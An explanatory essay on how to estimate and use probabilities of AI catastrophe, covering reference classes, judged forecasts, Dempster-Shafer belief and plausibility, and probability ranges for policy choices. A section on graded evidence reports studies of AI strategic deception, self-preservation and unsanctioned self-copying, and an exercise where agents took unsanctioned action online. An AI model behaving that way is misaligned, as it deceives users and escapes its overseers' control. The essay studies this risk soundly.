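The first class shows how much depends on judgement, because the same extinctions can give three different figures. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a figure of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the others have caused no known extinctions, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. The average across the 450 species of primate is 0.11%.

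The figures for inventions depend on a prior, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5). After seven threatening inventions without an extinction, that prior gives a 6.25% chance that the next one causes extinction, while Beta(0.01, 1) would give about 0.12%.

The range from 5% to 60% also mixes different quantities. The figures for governments and companies are shares of resources, while those for major inventions are the chance that one transforms society. A share of resources doesn't show whether an AI has taken over, because an AI could run 20% of the economy on its owners' instructions.

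Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is uniquely correct. They suggest that an insurer's estimate of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data used. But Freitas-Groff's figure changes by a factor of 450 depending on which animals count as intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far, though, in saying that such comparisons provide no evidence about losing control of AI. Many arguments for the danger are about intelligence in general, so anyone who makes them has to explain why only one intelligent species has driven many others to extinction. The comparisons are evidence about these arguments even if they can't be used to settle on a number.

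Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that the reference class problem affects subjective probabilities as well as frequencies. A forecaster who doesn't rely on frequencies still has to decide whether AI catastrophe is a case of a technology going wrong or of one species displacing another, and each description suggests a different probability.

### Theories and track records

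A good enough theory can justify a probability without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing computers with brains, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of such a system.

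Cosmos Institute contrasts AI risk with Covid-19. Epidemiologists fed hospital figures into models and tested the models against later deaths. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives its users, but they have no tested model for converting that rate into a probability of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats existential risk as a serious possibility but says there is no standard method for calculating its probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that people can't list all the relevant events in advance. Forecasters can set aside some probability for events they haven't listed, but they have little evidence about how much.

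The second premise therefore largely holds. It counts equally against very low estimates, since nobody has a theory from which to calculate those either.

The third premise is also mostly right for catastrophe itself, because forecasters have no large set of comparable, independent events to prove their skill on. Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestone is meaningful. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams, which they consider a poor guide to AI's effects on the world.

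### What governments owe the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that stops companies from releasing open AI models has to explain why, because it takes a benefit away from people who may reasonably doubt the danger. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they concentrate on reasons why risk estimates might be too high. For example, people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause.

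But leaving AI unrestricted also imposes a risk on people who may reasonably object to it. Better forecasts would not settle whether a restriction needs more justification than exposing people to a danger, because that is a question of political philosophy.

A government can also give reasons for a probability based on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasoning, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only combined answers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a single probability can be informative if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. The duty to give reasons therefore rules out unexplained numbers, but not all numbers based on judgement.

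The forecasters' reasons may turn out to be weak. One reason given in the tournament was that an AI might cool the Earth to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation but don't think it makes the forecasters' hunches more credible than anyone else's.

### Decisions without a stated probability

Defenders of judged probabilities reply that a government can't avoid them, because its decisions imply them. Suppose a rule costs US$50 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs US$100 trillion. If the government compares expected costs and benefits, the rule is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above:

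US$50 billion ÷ (0.5 × US$100 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is below 0.1%, whether or not it says so. But it may also doubt that the rule would work, or think that the rule violates someone's rights. Even if cost is its only objection, its decision shows only whether its estimate is above or below 0.1%.

Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability for the next one. They can fund several approaches, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and spend more on a programme once it has met its targets. So a government doesn't need a precise figure, but it still needs some view of likelihood to explain why it prepares for pandemics and not for an alien invasion.

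Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about officials using the figures in a calculation. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. They think nobody has good enough evidence to choose between the two estimates.

### Disagreement in words and in numbers

Words such as "negligible" hide how far apart people are. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) imagines one person who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both say they would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, but their numbers show that only the first would be surprised. She gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in 1,000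 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%.

Using numbers also exposes a mistake that nobody could have found if both people had only said that they would be "more concerned". The first person starts with an estimate of one in a million, but a 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 already contributes one in 100,000 to her present estimate. That is ten times her starting figure, so her numbers are incoherent. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, which would mean a rise to one in 100,000, and that would have been consistent.

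Giving a probability can reveal that people use the same word differently, though it doesn't remove every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

Even an accurate number can leave out something important. In Harford's example, planners at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. A probability of AI catastrophe likewise does not show how the catastrophe would happen, which a government needs to know to prevent it.

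### Other events that happen once

Investors price the chance that a particular company will go bankrupt, even though it never has before. They judge the details of the case to set that price, and people who never saw their reasoning act on it. Doctors similarly adjust a prognosis for a patient who differs from the average.

These examples show that people can usefully judge the probability of an event that happens only once. But investors estimating a company's risk of bankruptcy can draw on thousands of other bankruptcies, and they lose money if they misjudge the risk. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such cases to draw on and face no such penalty for being wrong.

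War is a closer comparison. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, reports that its combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, chosen afterwards, and the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border. It supports using judged probabilities when evidence is arriving and the outcome is months away, but forecasting an AI catastrophe in 2050 is much harder.

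### Belief and plausibility

A single probability combines the evidence for an event, the evidence against it and a guess about everything unknown. Lohn proposes reporting the three separately, using a theory Glenn Shafer published in 1976.

A player has seen three sides of Lohn's six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side is known to have a star, so the belief in a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are known to be blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance, and it would disappear if the player looked at the other three sides.

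Lohn writes this as a triplet of support for, support against and ignorance: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability from it, he leaves out the ignorance and divides the support for a star by the total support:

(1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn shows this with the 25% that the concerned group gave at the start of its 2023 debate with sceptics:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
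|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first triplet is like a 1,000-sided die whose sides are all visible, 250 of them with stars. The second is like a 1,000-sided die of which the player has seen only four sides, one with a star and three blank. If she has to bet immediately, she might offer the same price on either die. If she can look at more sides first, she should look at the second die's, because one more star would raise her estimate from 25% to 40%.

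The second 25% rests on the assumption that the 996 hidden sides have the same share of stars as the four visible ones. A player who assumed that half the hidden sides had stars would say 49.9%. So when an expert gives only a probability, readers cannot tell how much she knows or what she has assumed about the rest.

Lohn also shows that the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are compatible with the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. No one asked them for triplets, but their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

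### Combining experts who disagree

Dempster's rule, which Shafer named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, combines triplets from independent sources. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, and another is 20% and 80% certain. The analyst multiplies each part of the first triplet by each part of the second:

- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
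- both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

The rule discards the 0.29 and rescales the remaining 0.71 to total 1, so the combined belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. This is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the two figures as separate pieces of evidence, each mostly against catastrophe.

If the 85% and 80% represent ignorance instead, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence doesn't conflict. Belief rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and plausibility is 100%. Two experts who say "15%" and "20%" can therefore produce a combined belief of 4% or 32%, depending on whether the remainder is evidence against catastrophe or ignorance, which surveys rarely ask.

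The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI experts, because many of them have read the same arguments. If ten experts each gave 15% to catastrophe and the rest to ignorance, the rule would produce an 80% belief in catastrophe, even if all ten had relied on one article. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their answers.

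Zadeh (1986) made the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. He argued that discarding the conflict between sources can give absurd results when they disagree strongly. Suppose two investigators study an AI disaster. One gives 99% to deliberate misuse and 1% to a hardware fault. The other gives 99% to the AI escaping human control and 1% to a hardware fault. A hardware fault is the only cause they both allow, and the product of their figures for it is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and makes a hardware fault 100% certain, although both investigators thought it very unlikely.

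Ronald Yager's alternative rule counts conflict as ignorance. It would assign a belief of 0.01% to the hardware fault and the remaining 99.99% to ignorance, which describes what the investigators know much better. Dempster's rule also gives a more sensible result if the investigators are less certain. If each reserves 10% for ignorance and scales down the rest, the rule gives about 47% to misuse, 47% to loss of control and 1% to a hardware fault. But the analyst then has to decide how much ignorance to assign to each investigator, and Lohn accepts that no combination rule is right for every case.

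Lohn also admits that belief and plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Grading the evidence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the strength of the evidence from 19 studies without estimating any probability. The studies covered eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results applied to real use.

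Their overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the risk but has serious weaknesses. This is not a probability, and it differs from plausibility in Lohn's sense. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two available studies of AI that copies itself without permission gave conflicting evidence. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

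A regulator can use a grade like this to see which evidence is missing, but can't enter it into a cost-benefit comparison. The grade may also stay low however large the risk is. No study scored highly on whether its results apply to real use, and Uuk and colleagues say that responsible research may never reach that standard for the most dangerous properties. The grades cover models released up to mid-2025, so they leave out AISI's July 2026 exercise, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

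### Probability ranges

Imprecise probability replaces the single number with a range, such as 0.1% to 20%. Someone with a single probability has one fair price for a bet, whether buying or selling, but someone with this range has a highest buying price and a higher, separate lowest selling price. If a bet pays £100 if the event happens, she would buy it for up to 10p, sell it for £20 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

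A range is a step towards what *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends for major decisions about AI. The paper describes risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale of risk analyses, which runs from Level 1, where an assessor identifies the worst case, to Level 5, where the assessor presents a family of curves showing the probability of each amount of harm and the assessor's confidence in those estimates.

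Ranges can be slow to narrow as evidence comes in. To update one, the assessor applies Bayes' rule to every probability in it. Suppose she observes something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The bottom of the range rises from 0.1% to 1% and the top from 20% to 71%, so the range becomes much wider in percentage points. If she had claimed to know nothing and started with 0 to 100%, no evidence of this kind would change her range, because Bayes' rule doesn't change probabilities of 0% or 100%.

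### A choice that the range settles and one that it doesn't

The main drawback of a range is that it may not show which option is better. Take a range of 0.1% to 20%, roughly the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups' medians after their debate, and again suppose that the catastrophe would cost US$100 trillion. A government is considering two measures (all the figures are invented). One would require AI companies to report incidents and admit outside testers. The other would stop the development of more capable AI for five years.

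| | Reporting and testing | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | US$2 billion | US$5 trillion |
| Share of the risk it removes | 5% | 50% |
| Net benefit if the risk is 0.1% | US$3 billion | −US$4.95 trillion |
| Net benefit if the risk is 20% | US$998 billion | US$5 trillion |
| Risk at which it breaks even | 0.04% | 10% |

Reporting and testing are worth their cost at every probability in the range, so sceptics and worried experts can support them without agreeing on a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk, but they also want those policies to help if the risk is negligible. Reporting and testing would meet that stricter requirement only if they had other benefits, such as preventing ordinary accidents.

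The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the measure removed only 0.5% of the risk, it would break even at a probability of 0.4%, and the range would no longer settle whether to adopt it. The same would happen if the range included the most sceptical forecaster in the debate, who gave one in a million, so one extreme answer can be enough to prevent a decision.

The range doesn't settle whether to choose the pause, which is better than reporting and testing only if the risk is above about 11%. A single estimate of 5% or 15% would settle it, but the evidence gives no reason to prefer one of those numbers to the other. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, the pause is a bad idea at any probability, and the government should investigate its effects before arguing about the size of the risk.

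When a range doesn't settle a choice, the government needs another rule. Gasiola and colleagues note that a cautious regulator can use the top of the range, while one that wants to avoid unnecessary rules can use the bottom. Here the top favours the pause, and the bottom favours reporting and testing.

A compromise is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smaller, where regret is the difference between an option's result and that of the better option. If the government pauses and the risk is 0.1%, its regret is about US$4.95 trillion. If it only requires reporting and testing and the risk is 20%, its regret is about US$4 trillion, so it should choose reporting and testing. But if the top of the range were 25%, the concerned group's median before the debate, the second regret would be US$6.25 trillion and the government should pause.

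More research would help with the decision only if it moved the whole range to one side of 11%. Narrowing the range to 0.1% to 8% would rule out the pause, even though the highest estimate would still be 80 times the lowest, while narrowing it to 1% to 15% would leave the choice open.
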